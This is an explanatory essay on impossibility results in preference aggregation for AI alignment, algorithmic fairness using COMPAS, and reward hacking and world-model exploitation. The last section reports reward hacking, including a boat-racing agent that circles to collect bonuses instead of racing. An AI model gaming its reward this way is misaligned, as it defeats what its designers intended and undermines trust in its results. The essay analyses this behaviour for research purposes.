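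Mishra's model also contains such numbers, since each person's ranking comes from a numerical reward function, but Arrow's theorem applies because the voting rule uses only the rankings. Several other proposals keep the numbers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies "linear" social choice, in which each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. It shows that maximising total welfare is then a linear optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve.

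*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids comparing people's units when an AI system needs a single policy for people with different reward functions. It measures a person's preferences by the volume of possible policies that the person likes less or more than a given one. If Ann prefers a policy to 90 per cent of the alternatives, she does so whether her rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The method has a drawback similar to the Borda count's, because a policy's standing depends on which other policies are possible.

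A method that uses the strength of people's preferences can still treat some people badly. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* examines a 2018 proposal to fit a linear model to each person's views on dilemmas facing self-driving cars and then average the models' weights. Suppose 60 per cent of people share one set of weights and the other 40 per cent have exactly the opposite weights. The average is the majority's weights multiplied by 0.2, so the car follows the majority's preference in every dilemma, even though no single person is a dictator.

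### Sampling, restricted choices and chance

Developers hear from only some people about some questions, and a model can't learn every possible combination of answers. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models both limits with a mechanism that sees a random sample of individual opinions on individual issues and picks one of the available policies.

If every issue has two possible answers, the mechanism can choose the policy that agrees with most of the sample. With enough data, this policy is almost as good for the whole population as the best one available. A more flexible set of policies requires a larger sample, and halving the error takes roughly four times as much data. Qiu notes that the comparisons in RLHF have two answers, so Arrow's theorem might not seem to apply to them.

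However, three comparisons between the same three responses can form a Condorcet cycle, so that no ranking agrees with all three majorities. Qiu's mechanism would then choose the ranking that fits the most judgements. With Mishra's percentages, that is response 2, then 3, then 1. This ranking goes against the 55 per cent who prefer response 1 to response 2, because the other two majorities are larger. The majorities still form a cycle, but the mechanism can produce a ranking by giving up independence between the three responses.

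Qiu proves a counterpart of Arrow's theorem for issues with three or more answers and no restrictions on the policy. No mechanism can satisfy probabilistic versions of unanimity and independence along with "convergence", which means that if the population isn't evenly divided between two answers, the mechanism almost always ranks them the same way once the sample is large. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, each of which votes as one. No two answers can then tie, so by convergence the mechanism settles on a fixed ranking. Arrow's theorem implies that one bloc must be a dictator, which is impossible because the mechanism treats blocs of equal size the same way.

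Without convergence, we could pick a person at random and follow their ballot. The result is always a consistent ranking that respects unanimity. The chance that *a* ranks above *b* is the share of people who rank it there, so it doesn't depend on other options. Nobody knows in advance whose ballot will count. This might be acceptable for the style of a chatbot's jokes, but it would be unacceptable for requests to help build a weapon, because if 1 per cent of people wanted the model to help, it would help 1 per cent of the time.

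Qiu's stronger theorem shows when restrictions on the policy are enough to avoid the impossibility. The order "*u* above *v*" is privileged if, whenever a policy that ranks *v* above *u* is available, the same policy with those two swapped is also available. Each privileged order gives an arrow from *u* to *v*. If the arrows for any issue form a loop through three or more answers, no mechanism meets the requirements. For every pattern of arrows without such a loop, Qiu constructs at least one set of policies for which some mechanism meets the requirements, but other sets with the same pattern may not allow one.

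Under Arrow's assumptions every order is privileged, so there are always loops. A language model may have tendencies from its earlier training, such as treating similar cases alike, that remove some of the arrows, but Qiu points out that these tendencies are only probabilistic. The theorem is therefore a reason to look for loops in a real model, but it doesn't establish that the model has them.

### Leaving some options unranked

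Another way to avoid the theorem is to leave some pairs of options unranked. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) cite Arrow's result as a reason designers must choose between desirable properties. They distinguish combining moral values, which they represent by numbers, from combining people's choices. Their rules for combining choices accept incomplete rankings and return a set of acceptable options. Arrow's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply to these rules, because it covers only rules that produce a complete ranking for the group.

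For example, we could rank one option above another only if everyone does, and return every option that has nothing above it. This rule respects unanimity, has no dictator, and its ranking of two options doesn't depend on a third. But it gives everyone a veto, so it often rules out few options. For Ann, Ben and Carol, it returns all three dishes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and co-authors, notes that a theorem similar to Arrow's covers rules that return a winner or a set of winners. So whether a particular rule escapes the impossibility depends on how we restate independence for winners.

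Eckersley recommends incomplete rankings for a different reason. Even one person's ethical principles can form a cycle, as the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed for principles about populations. Start with a small population *A* of very happy people:

1. Make everyone in *A* slightly happier and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. The new population, *A*+, seems no worse than *A*.
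2. Replace *A*+ with an equally large population *B* in which everyone has the same low but positive welfare, a little above that of the people we added. If we added enough people, *B* seems no worse than *A*+, because it is equal.
3. Make everyone in *B* slightly happier. The result, *D*, is better than *B*.
4. Everyone in *D* still has a life barely worth living, so *A* seems at least as good as *D*.

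The first three steps imply that *D* is better than *A*, which contradicts the fourth. The proof involves no voters, and therefore no pivotal voter. It shares only the cycle with Arrow's theorem, so comparing people's preferences more accurately wouldn't resolve the contradiction.

Eckersley proposes letting the system treat some comparisons as uncertain. At least two comparisons in a cycle must be uncertain, because if only one were, transitivity would determine it from the others. Alternatively, the system can assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the *n* steps in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each step add up to at least 1. At least one step therefore has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated, which is 25 per cent for the four steps above.

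An uncertain system still has to decide what to do, and in a hospital, doing nothing may be the worst option. Eckersley suggests that the system could ask for human supervision, look for a clearly better option or choose at random, but admits that none of these is ideal.

### Choices that belong to one person

Mishra also uses a theorem that Sen published in 1970. It concerns decisions that a person should be free to make alone, such as the colour of their walls. Sen proved that if ballots are unrestricted, no rule can both respect unanimity and give at least two people each the final say over one pair of options.

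In Sen's example, a novel could be read by a prudish man, a lewd man, or nobody. The prude would most like nobody to read it, then himself, then the lewd man. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, then himself, then nobody. If each man decides about his own reading, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", and "the lewd man reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "the prude reads it" to "the lewd man reads it", so the three options form a cycle.

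Mishra's version of Sen's example involves two people and three statements about a political party, but it doesn't produce a cycle because one of the statements meets every requirement. Sen's theorem is still correct, and Mishra concludes from it that no democratically trained model can respect every user's private preferences. Mishra therefore recommends building models for particular groups and purposes.

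The conflict in Sen's example arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If users care only about their own AI assistant, a system can give each of them what they want without violating unanimity. Baum and Slavkovik describe a person who considers nudity wrong and wants their phone to block it. They argue that letting other users decide what the phone shows would violate that person's autonomy. Sen's theorem matters when people also have strong views about each other's assistants. Designers then have to decide whether those views should count.

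### Is the theorem a limit on alignment?

Arrow's theorem is most convincing as a limit on methods that use only comparisons, because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. If such a method has to rank three or more responses for any possible population, it must fail at least one of Arrow's requirements. Collecting more comparisons or training a better reward model won't change that. Developers who say they simply follow people's preferences have therefore chosen which requirement to give up, even if they didn't notice.

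This is part of Baum and Slavkovik's broader argument that combining people's opinions doesn't avoid moral decisions, since someone still has to decide whose opinions count and how much weight each gets. Baum (2020) had already asked, in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, how to define the society whose views an AI system should follow. This argument doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem, because even a perfect voting rule wouldn't determine who should be allowed to vote.

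The case against starts with independence, the least convincing of the five requirements. Someone who ranks twenty dishes between pizza and curry probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks them next to each other, but independence forces a rule to ignore this information. Conitzer and co-authors treat the theorem as the start of a large body of research on what happens when we weaken Arrow's requirements, and they want developers to use that research.

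The requirement that there be no dictator is also weak. Mishra points out that a rule under which two people share all the power would meet it, though nobody would call that democratic. A method can also fail one of Arrow's requirements and still be tolerable. The theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls their way of combining preferences neutral, but it doesn't rule out a model that serves a diverse population well.

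### Arrow and Gödel in one framework

Arrow's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem both show that reasonable requirements conflict, and people have long suspected a deeper connection. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*, express both in terms of what they call a self-reference system. It consists of expressions, codes for the expressions, and a way of applying an expression to a code:

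| | Arithmetic | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions | Formulas | Complete sets of ballots |
| Codes | Numbers | Rankings, plus a symbol **c** for a cycle |
| How expressions get their codes | Numbering the formulas | The voting rule |
| Applying an expression to a code | Putting the number into the formula | Merging the ranking into one voter's ballot |

Livson and Prokopenko then ask whether a system contains an expression that can detect, from the codes alone, when two other expressions contradict each other. In arithmetic, the formula "*x* has a proof" does this if the theory is consistent in a suitably strong sense. They show that such a theory can't also be complete, which is Gödel's theorem.

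In voting, no expression can do it if the rule satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator. Livson and Prokopenko prove that two sets of ballots then exist that contradict each other for every voter but both produce a cycle. Under majority voting, the ballots of Ann, Ben and Carol are one such set, and the same ballots with every ranking reversed are another. Both sets have the code **c**, so nothing that depends only on the code can distinguish them.

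Both theorems thus become statements about what a system can determine from its own codes. But Livson and Prokopenko acknowledge that fixed points, which are central to diagonal arguments, have opposite effects in the two fields. In arithmetic, the fixed point is Gödel's sentence, which makes completeness impossible. In voting, a voter is a dictator exactly when merging the group's ranking into that voter's ballot never changes the ballot, which makes every set of ballots a fixed point. A rule that copies the dictator's ballot does make contradictions detectable.

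The two failures also have different causes. A formula's number preserves the formula's meaning, and the failure arises when a sentence refers to its own number. Group rankings discard most of the information on the ballots, and the failure there is that two contradictory sets of ballots receive the same code. Any code would fail in that case, with or without self-reference. Livson and Prokopenko must use Arrow's requirements to prove separately that the two sets of ballots exist. Their framework doesn't derive Arrow's theorem from a diagonal argument, and its way of applying expressions doesn't match the one in Lawvere's theorem.

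"Incomputability" therefore has an unusual meaning here. Three voters can rank three dishes without ties in only 216 combinations, so a computer could store the results of any voting rule in a short table. Computability in the ordinary sense matters only if there are infinitely many voters. In 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that Arrow's requirements are then compatible, because raising an option one ballot at a time may never reach a pivotal voter. But *Arrow's Theorem and Turing Computability* (Mihara, 1997) proved that a dictator is again unavoidable if an algorithm must be able to determine which of any two options the group prefers.

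## Base rates: why fairness measures conflict

If two groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of them have the property a score predicts, an imperfect score that passes one common test of fairness must fail another. Researchers proved this in 2016, during a public argument about a score that American courts use.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire that covers prior arrests, employment and housing but not race. Courts use the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

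Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. They worked for the news organisation ProPublica and counted scores of 5 or more as high risk. The table combines their results with the error rates given in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026):

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
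|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low-risk label, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those with a high-risk label | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on figures like those in the third row, which show that a high-risk label meant about the same thing for both groups. CJI, a criminal justice research organisation, published a rejoinder that also found no predictive bias by race in the same data.

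ProPublica and Northpointe were asking different questions. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know how likely they are to get a high score anyway. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that a test can serve judges well and still look very different to the people it wrongly labels.

### Three requirements

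Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, turned the dispute into a theorem about scores that represent probabilities. They call people "positive" if they have the predicted property and "negative" if they don't, and they consider three requirements:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, among people with score *v*, a share *v* are positive.
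- **Balance for the positive class:** positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** negative people have the same average score in both groups.

By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions in only two cases. The first is when the score is always right, giving 1 to every positive person and 0 to everyone else. The second is when the groups have equal base rates, because we can then give everyone the base rate as their score, though that score would not tell people apart.

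One of their examples is a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. Suppose the test gives everyone a score of either 80 or 20 per cent, and we try it on 100 women and 100 men:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% | 50, including 40 carriers | 20, including 16 carriers |
| Score of 20% | 50, including 10 carriers | 80, including 16 carriers |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
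| Average score of carriers | 68% | 50% |
| Average score of non-carriers | 32% | 23.5% |

The test is calibrated for both sexes, but it violates both balance requirements. Female carriers get higher scores than male carriers, and healthy women get higher scores than healthy men.

### The proof

Calibration makes the average score in each group equal its base rate *p*. The scores of the 50 women who were given 80 per cent add up to 40, which is also the number of carriers among them, and the same holds for every other score.

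We can also work out that average from its two parts. If positive people average *x* and negative people average *y*, the whole group averages *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Calibration therefore requires:

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*

Solving for the base rate gives:

*p* = *y*/(1 − *x* + *y*)

If the score meets both balance requirements, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, so *p* must be the same too, unless 1 − *x* + *y* is zero and we can't divide by it. Since scores range from 0 to 1, this happens only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

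For women in the example, the formula gives 0.32/(1 − 0.68 + 0.32), or 50 per cent. Suppose we restored balance by raising men's scores to match the women's averages of 68 per cent for carriers and 32 per cent for non-carriers. The average score among all men would then be 0.32 × 0.68 + 0.68 × 0.32, or about 44 per cent, so the test would predict about 44 carriers among 100 men when there are only 32.

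### Yes-or-no predictions

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for tools that only sort people into high and low risk. It uses three measures:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative people whom the tool labels high risk.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of positive people whom the tool labels low risk.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk label who are positive.

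As a share of the whole group, the people correctly labelled high risk make up *p*(1 − FNR), and those wrongly labelled high risk make up (1 − *p*)FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for every correct one. So (1 − *p*)FPR equals *p*(1 − FNR) times that ratio, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or finds no positive people. If we treat a score of 80 per cent as positive in the carrier test, the PPV is 80 per cent for both sexes. But the test wrongly flags 20 per cent of healthy women and 6 per cent of healthy men. It also misses 20 per cent of female carriers and 50 per cent of male carriers.

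In the data that Chouldechova used, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If both groups had a PPV of 59.1 per cent, lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level would raise their false negative rate to around 70 per cent. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to equalise both error rates and let the PPVs differ.

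The identity shows that some imbalance was unavoidable, but not that all of it was due to the two races' overall base rates. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the ratio was still 1.7.

A calibrated score can also lead to decisions with equal error rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, credit Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar with working out when this is possible. This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, because their balance requirements apply to scores, not decisions.

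In the carrier example, we could flag about two thirds of the higher-scoring women, chosen at random. Among men, we could flag everyone with the higher score and a random 8 per cent of the rest. We would then flag about 54 per cent of carriers and 14 per cent of healthy people in each sex. But the PPV would be 80 per cent for women and 65 per cent for men, and we would leave about a third of the higher-scoring women unflagged for no medical reason.

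### What the argument needs

The base-rate argument applies to every imperfect score in every population where the base rates differ, whether the scores come from a neural network, a questionnaire or a judge's intuition. The same identity constrains a filter for harmful requests. The proof doesn't use self-reference or require anyone to construct a difficult case. Rice's theorem, by contrast, shows that any safety checker fails on some program, which engineers may never need to run.

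The identity requires a record of who is positive, but it holds for whatever outcomes we record, even if the record is wrong. The Broward County data record arrests rather than crimes, and Chouldechova points out that US police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in the latest figures at the time. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates can differ even when the groups behave identically.

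*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it changes the PPV but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity ProPublica reported remains.

### How large the conflict is

Measures calculated from real data are almost never exactly equal, so a theorem about exact equality alone would have little practical importance. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore proved an approximate version. Suppose a score meets each of their three requirements to within a proportion ε. Then either the groups' base rates differ by at most *f*(ε), or positive people in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(ε), where:

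*f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

*f*(ε) goes to zero as ε shrinks, so the conflict remains when we allow a tiny error. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, *f*(ε) is about 0.105. If the groups' base rates differ by 12 percentage points, as in the COMPAS data, people in the positive class would then have to receive an average score of nearly 90 per cent. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, *f*(ε) is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules out anything for a gap of 12 points.

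We can calculate the size of the conflict exactly if we insist on perfect calibration. Subtracting the second group's accounting equation from the first's gives:

*p*₁(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)(*y*₁ − *y*₂) = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(1 − *x*₂ + *y*₂)

The left side is a weighted average of the two violations of balance, which is 13 percentage points in the carrier example. The right side is smaller when the base rates are closer or the score better separates positive people from negative ones, so better prediction reduces the conflict even if it never becomes perfect.

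*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when all the measures may differ slightly between two groups. It counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV, in whole percentages, that the groups could have. Across all pairs of base rates, there were 3,640 combinations when the measures had to match exactly and 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. When they could differ by up to 5 points, there were many combinations if the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

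They also searched five real data sets for selections of people that met the relaxed requirements. In results from a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the base rates were 40 per cent for rural pupils and 28 per cent for urban ones, they found such selections at sizes from 5 to 90 per cent of all pupils. For a German exam with base rates of 27 and 9 per cent, they found none.

These results show that nearly equal measures are often arithmetically possible, but not that a model can achieve them. Bell and colleagues made their selections using the true outcomes, which a model has to predict from other information.

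A tolerance in percentage points can also allow large relative differences when the rates are low. With the COMPAS base rates, suppose a tool misses 70 per cent of reoffenders in both groups and, among defendants who don't reoffend, flags 10 per cent of black defendants and 5 per cent of white defendants. The PPVs are then 76 and 79 per cent, so none of the three measures differs by more than 5 points between the groups. But black defendants who don't reoffend are twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label, which is about the ratio that ProPublica objected to.

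*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) uses findings like these to argue that developers should keep several measures even if they conflict in theory. It cites tests on 18 data sets in which many models came close to meeting conflicting measures. Another concern is that fairness constraints make predictions less accurate. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) tested this on COMPAS and found no loss in the kind of accuracy it argues is important.

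### More measures, more conflicts

In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) derive the classical conflicts from one averaging identity, which generalizes the accounting above. They consider three kinds of equality between groups: the same distribution of scores overall, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score. If the groups' base rates differ, a useful score can satisfy two of these only if it is perfect.

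They also give a lower bound for yes-or-no decisions. The gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions, plus the larger of their gaps in false positive and false negative rates, must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between 1 − FNR and FPR in either group. For COMPAS, this bound is about 3.5 points. The actual gaps in error rates are around 20 points, so a tool that separated reoffenders from others as well as COMPAS does could in principle have much smaller gaps, but it would lose the roughly equal PPVs that Northpointe relied on.

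The theorem in their title is broader but less worrying. They prove that if the groups' data differ in any way, even with equal base rates, no finite checklist of measures can certify that a model is fair. Each measure compares the average of some quantity in the two groups, and however many quantities we check, the groups may differ in another.

But the remaining difference may have nothing to do with fairness, because the theorem covers any difference between the groups' data. In the COMPAS experiment, two well-chosen measures were enough to make the remaining difference too small to detect.

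### Whether fairness requires these measures

The conflict matters less if fairness doesn't require all of the measures. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) goes further and argues that fairness requires none of the standard statistical measures except perhaps calibration.

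Hedden imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then assigning people to two rooms at random. A program predicts each toss by reading the label. It uses the number as the score and predicts heads if the number is above one half. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, the results could be:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
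| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score when the coin lands heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score when the coin lands tails | 31% | 48% |

The program makes the best possible predictions and ignores which room people are in, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Yet it violates every measure Hedden considers except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. The error rates differ between the rooms because the coins in room B are closer to 50–50 and so harder to predict. If a perfectly fair program can violate a measure, that measure can't be a requirement of fairness.

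This argument is about predictions, not how people use them. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that using a fair prediction can have unfair results. In such cases, the best remedy may be to change the decisions or the social conditions behind the data rather than the prediction.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a rejoinder by Corinna Hertweck, Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, who argue that predictions about people differ morally from predictions about coins. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a tool such as COMPAS judges a defendant by what similar people did. On their view, a fairness measure that is irrelevant to coins may still be a requirement when we predict what people will do.

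Calibration alone is also a weak guarantee of fairness. *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* (Stewart 2024) describes three black defendants who each get a score of two thirds and three white defendants who each get one third. Two of the black defendants and one of the white defendants reoffend, so the scores are calibrated. But each score is just the base rate for the defendant's race, and the black defendant who doesn't reoffend has good reason to complain. Hedden can reply that fairness may also require ignoring race, but calibration doesn't include that requirement.

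Stewart considers what would follow if each measure had to hold for every possible group in the population. Calibration would then require perfect prediction. Equal average scores among people with the same outcome would require giving those people identical scores, which we could do by giving everyone the same score. Stewart therefore concludes that meeting this second requirement is not enough for fairness. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, instead modifies the conflicting measures to make them compatible.

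Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates don't prove a prediction unfair, but they may still be unacceptable when a false positive keeps someone in jail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends choosing the measure according to the decision. Equal false positive rates may matter most for detention, and equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second examination. A doctor who applies one threshold to all patients needs a calibrated score.

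### Changing the base rates

The impossibility proofs take base rates as given, but people may behave differently if they know how an institution will classify them and what rewards or penalties will follow. Penn and Patty use this response to remove the conflict. The institution first adds randomness to its classifications so that both groups have the same error rates. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties until the same share of each group complies with the rules. The groups now have equal base rates as well as equal error rates, so by Chouldechova's identity their PPVs are equal too.

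The drawback is that people with the same classification may face different consequences depending on their group. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, and they identify many situations in which equal penalties are enough. But a criminal court using the method could treat people of one race more harshly than people of another race with the same risk label.

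## Carrying a proof over to a new requirement

After proving that nothing meets one requirement, researchers often try to reuse the proof for a similar one. This works only if the new problem has everything the proof relies on. In 2022 one group proved a theorem about reward functions. In 2026 another group tried to prove the same thing about models of the environment, but only part of the proof carried over.

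### Unhackable rewards

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the reward function its designers gave it but does badly at what they wanted. In one boat-racing game, the system steered in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the course. The reward function it maximised was a proxy for the true reward, which expresses what the designers wanted.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy reward. They call a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy with higher expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward. An unhackable proxy may still rate two policies as equal when one has a higher expected true reward.

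Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a separate reward for each room:

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Unhackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | Ignoring the kitchen can hide a difference but never reverse one |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No | The proxy ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together |
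| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Cleaning more rooms is always truly better |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No | The proxy ranks the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen (worth 3) |

Roughly, a proxy can leave out some details if together they matter no more than any single detail it includes.

### Why almost no proxy qualifies

The proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable only because the robot's plans are all-or-nothing. Suppose the robot may also act at random. It could clean only the attic every day, or clean the kitchen every day and the attic with 90 per cent probability. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, by 1 to 0.9, but the second scores higher on the true reward, by 1.9 to 1.

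Skalse and colleagues proved that when the domain includes all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof is easiest for non-stationary policies, whose choices may depend on earlier events. Such a policy can choose randomly between two plans at the start and then keep to the chosen one. Two unhackable, non-constant reward functions must share a best policy and a worst policy, and mixing these in different proportions gives any value in between. Suppose some other policy is worth the same as a mix with a 30 per cent chance of following the best policy under the first reward function, but a 50 per cent chance under the second. A mix with a 40 per cent chance is then better than this policy under the first function and worse under the second, which makes the pair hackable. Two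 unhackable, non-constant reward functions must therefore agree on where each policy falls between worst and best, so they rank all policies identically.

This doesn't work for stationary policies, which depend only on the current situation. In a corridor, a robot that tosses a coin once and keeps walking in that direction will reach an end. A robot that tosses a coin before each step wanders about. Skalse and colleagues therefore used a different fact, that a policy's value is linear in how often it takes each action in each situation:

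value = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) × *F*(*s*, *a*)

The sum runs over all situations *s* and actions *a*. *R* is the reward function, and *F*(*s*, *a*) is the "visit count", the expected number of times the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, with later times counting less.

We can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The points with the same value under one reward function form a flat surface, or a line if there are only two coordinates. Each policy's point lies on one such surface for the proxy and one for the true reward. If the two surfaces differ, they cross at that point and form a wedge where the proxy is higher than at the point and the true reward is lower. Any policy in the wedge makes the pair hackable. If there are policies in every direction around the point, some lie in the wedge, so an unhackable pair must have the same surface there. All the surfaces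 of one reward function are parallel, so the two reward functions agree everywhere about which policies are equally good. Since an unhackable pair can't rank the other policies in opposite orders, the two reward functions are equivalent.

The proof needs only one small patch of policies that extends in every direction. The set of nearly optimal policies and the set of policies that rarely act at random each contain such a patch, so the theorem still applies when we consider only one of these sets.

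### Finite sets of policies

If the set of policies is finite, the wedge may be empty. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, though the theorem needs one more condition, which they overlooked. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite and stops as soon as two policies tie. By then the ranking has changed, but no pair of policies has switched order.

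Changing one number in the cleaning robot example is enough to show the idea. The true rewards are 2 for the kitchen, 1.5 for the bedroom and 1 for the third room. A proxy that lowers only the kitchen's reward keeps the same ranking until that reward reaches 1.5, where the kitchen ties with the bedroom. The proxy with this tie is unhackable. At 1.4, the proxy ranks the bedroom above the kitchen and becomes hackable.

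The result covers all deterministic policies, because a finite environment has only finitely many. But it guarantees very little simplification. Skalse and colleagues worked through an environment with two situations and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. In that environment, no reward function can make three of them tie unless all four tie.

### From reward functions to world models

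A world model is an AI system's learned model of how its environment responds to its actions. Planning inside a world model takes fewer resources than trial and error in the real world, but the planner may exploit the model's mistakes. For instance, in a simulated maze, it may plan a route through a wall that is missing from the model. Researchers call this model exploitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) adapts the definition of a hackable pair by replacing the two reward functions with two transition models, which give the chances of moving from one situation to another. Both models use the same reward function. Two transition models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

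The coin-tossing proof carries over unchanged. It relies only on the value of a mix being the weighted average of the values of its parts, which is true in every environment. Two world models are therefore exploitable on the set of all non-stationary policies unless they are equivalent or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The main proof does not carry over, because value isn't linear in the transition model. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it spends on a ledge, and each step counts 10 per cent less than the one before. The ledge is worth 10 if the robot never falls off and 1 if it always falls after the first step. A model halfway between these, with a 50 per cent chance of falling after each step, makes the ledge worth about 1.8, whereas linearity would make it 5.5. A policy's visit counts also depend on the environment, so the same policy is at a different point under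 each model. The flat surfaces in the 2022 proof are therefore no longer in the same space and don't form a wedge.

A reduction doesn't help either. Bhamidipaty and colleagues showed that every exploitable pair of world models gives rise to a hackable pair of reward functions. Proving that exploitation is unavoidable would require the converse, which is false. Suppose an agent has only two policies, always saying yes and always saying no. One reward function rewards yes and another rewards no, whatever the situation. This pair is hackable. But a mistake about the environment doesn't change how often either policy says yes, so under either reward function, the ranking of the two policies is the same in every world model.

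Their solution was to look at how value depends on the policy instead. It is a rational function of the policy's action probabilities, meaning one polynomial divided by another. If the robot on the ledge chooses to stay with probability *q* at each step, for example, the ledge is worth 1/(1 − 0.9*q*). In general, the values of the different situations solve a system of linear equations, and the solution of such a system is always a ratio of this kind. The new proof has three steps:

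1. For each policy in a small patch, find the direction of change that each world model counts as the steepest improvement.
2. If the two directions differ anywhere, some small change to the policy is an improvement under one model and makes things worse under the other. The policies on either side of that change form an exploitable pair.
3. If the directions agree throughout the patch, they agree for all policies, because two rational functions that are equal throughout a patch are equal everywhere. The two models then rank all policies identically.

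So the original conclusion also holds for world models, including on nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies. The new proof includes the 2022 theorem as a special case, because value is a rational function of the policy for any reward function.

### The positive result does not carry over

The finite-set result is false for world models, partly because its proof negates a reward function. A transition model can't be negated because probabilities can't be negative.

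Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a counterexample with two situations and two actions, which we can picture as a robot porter that meets two kinds of door. The robot earns 1 for pushing the first kind or pulling the second, and nothing otherwise. It is equally likely to start at either kind. Its three available policies are to act correctly at both kinds, to act incorrectly at both, and to always push. Whatever a world model predicts about which door comes next, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing and the third earns something in between. All world models are therefore equivalent, so every unexploitable pair is also equivalent.

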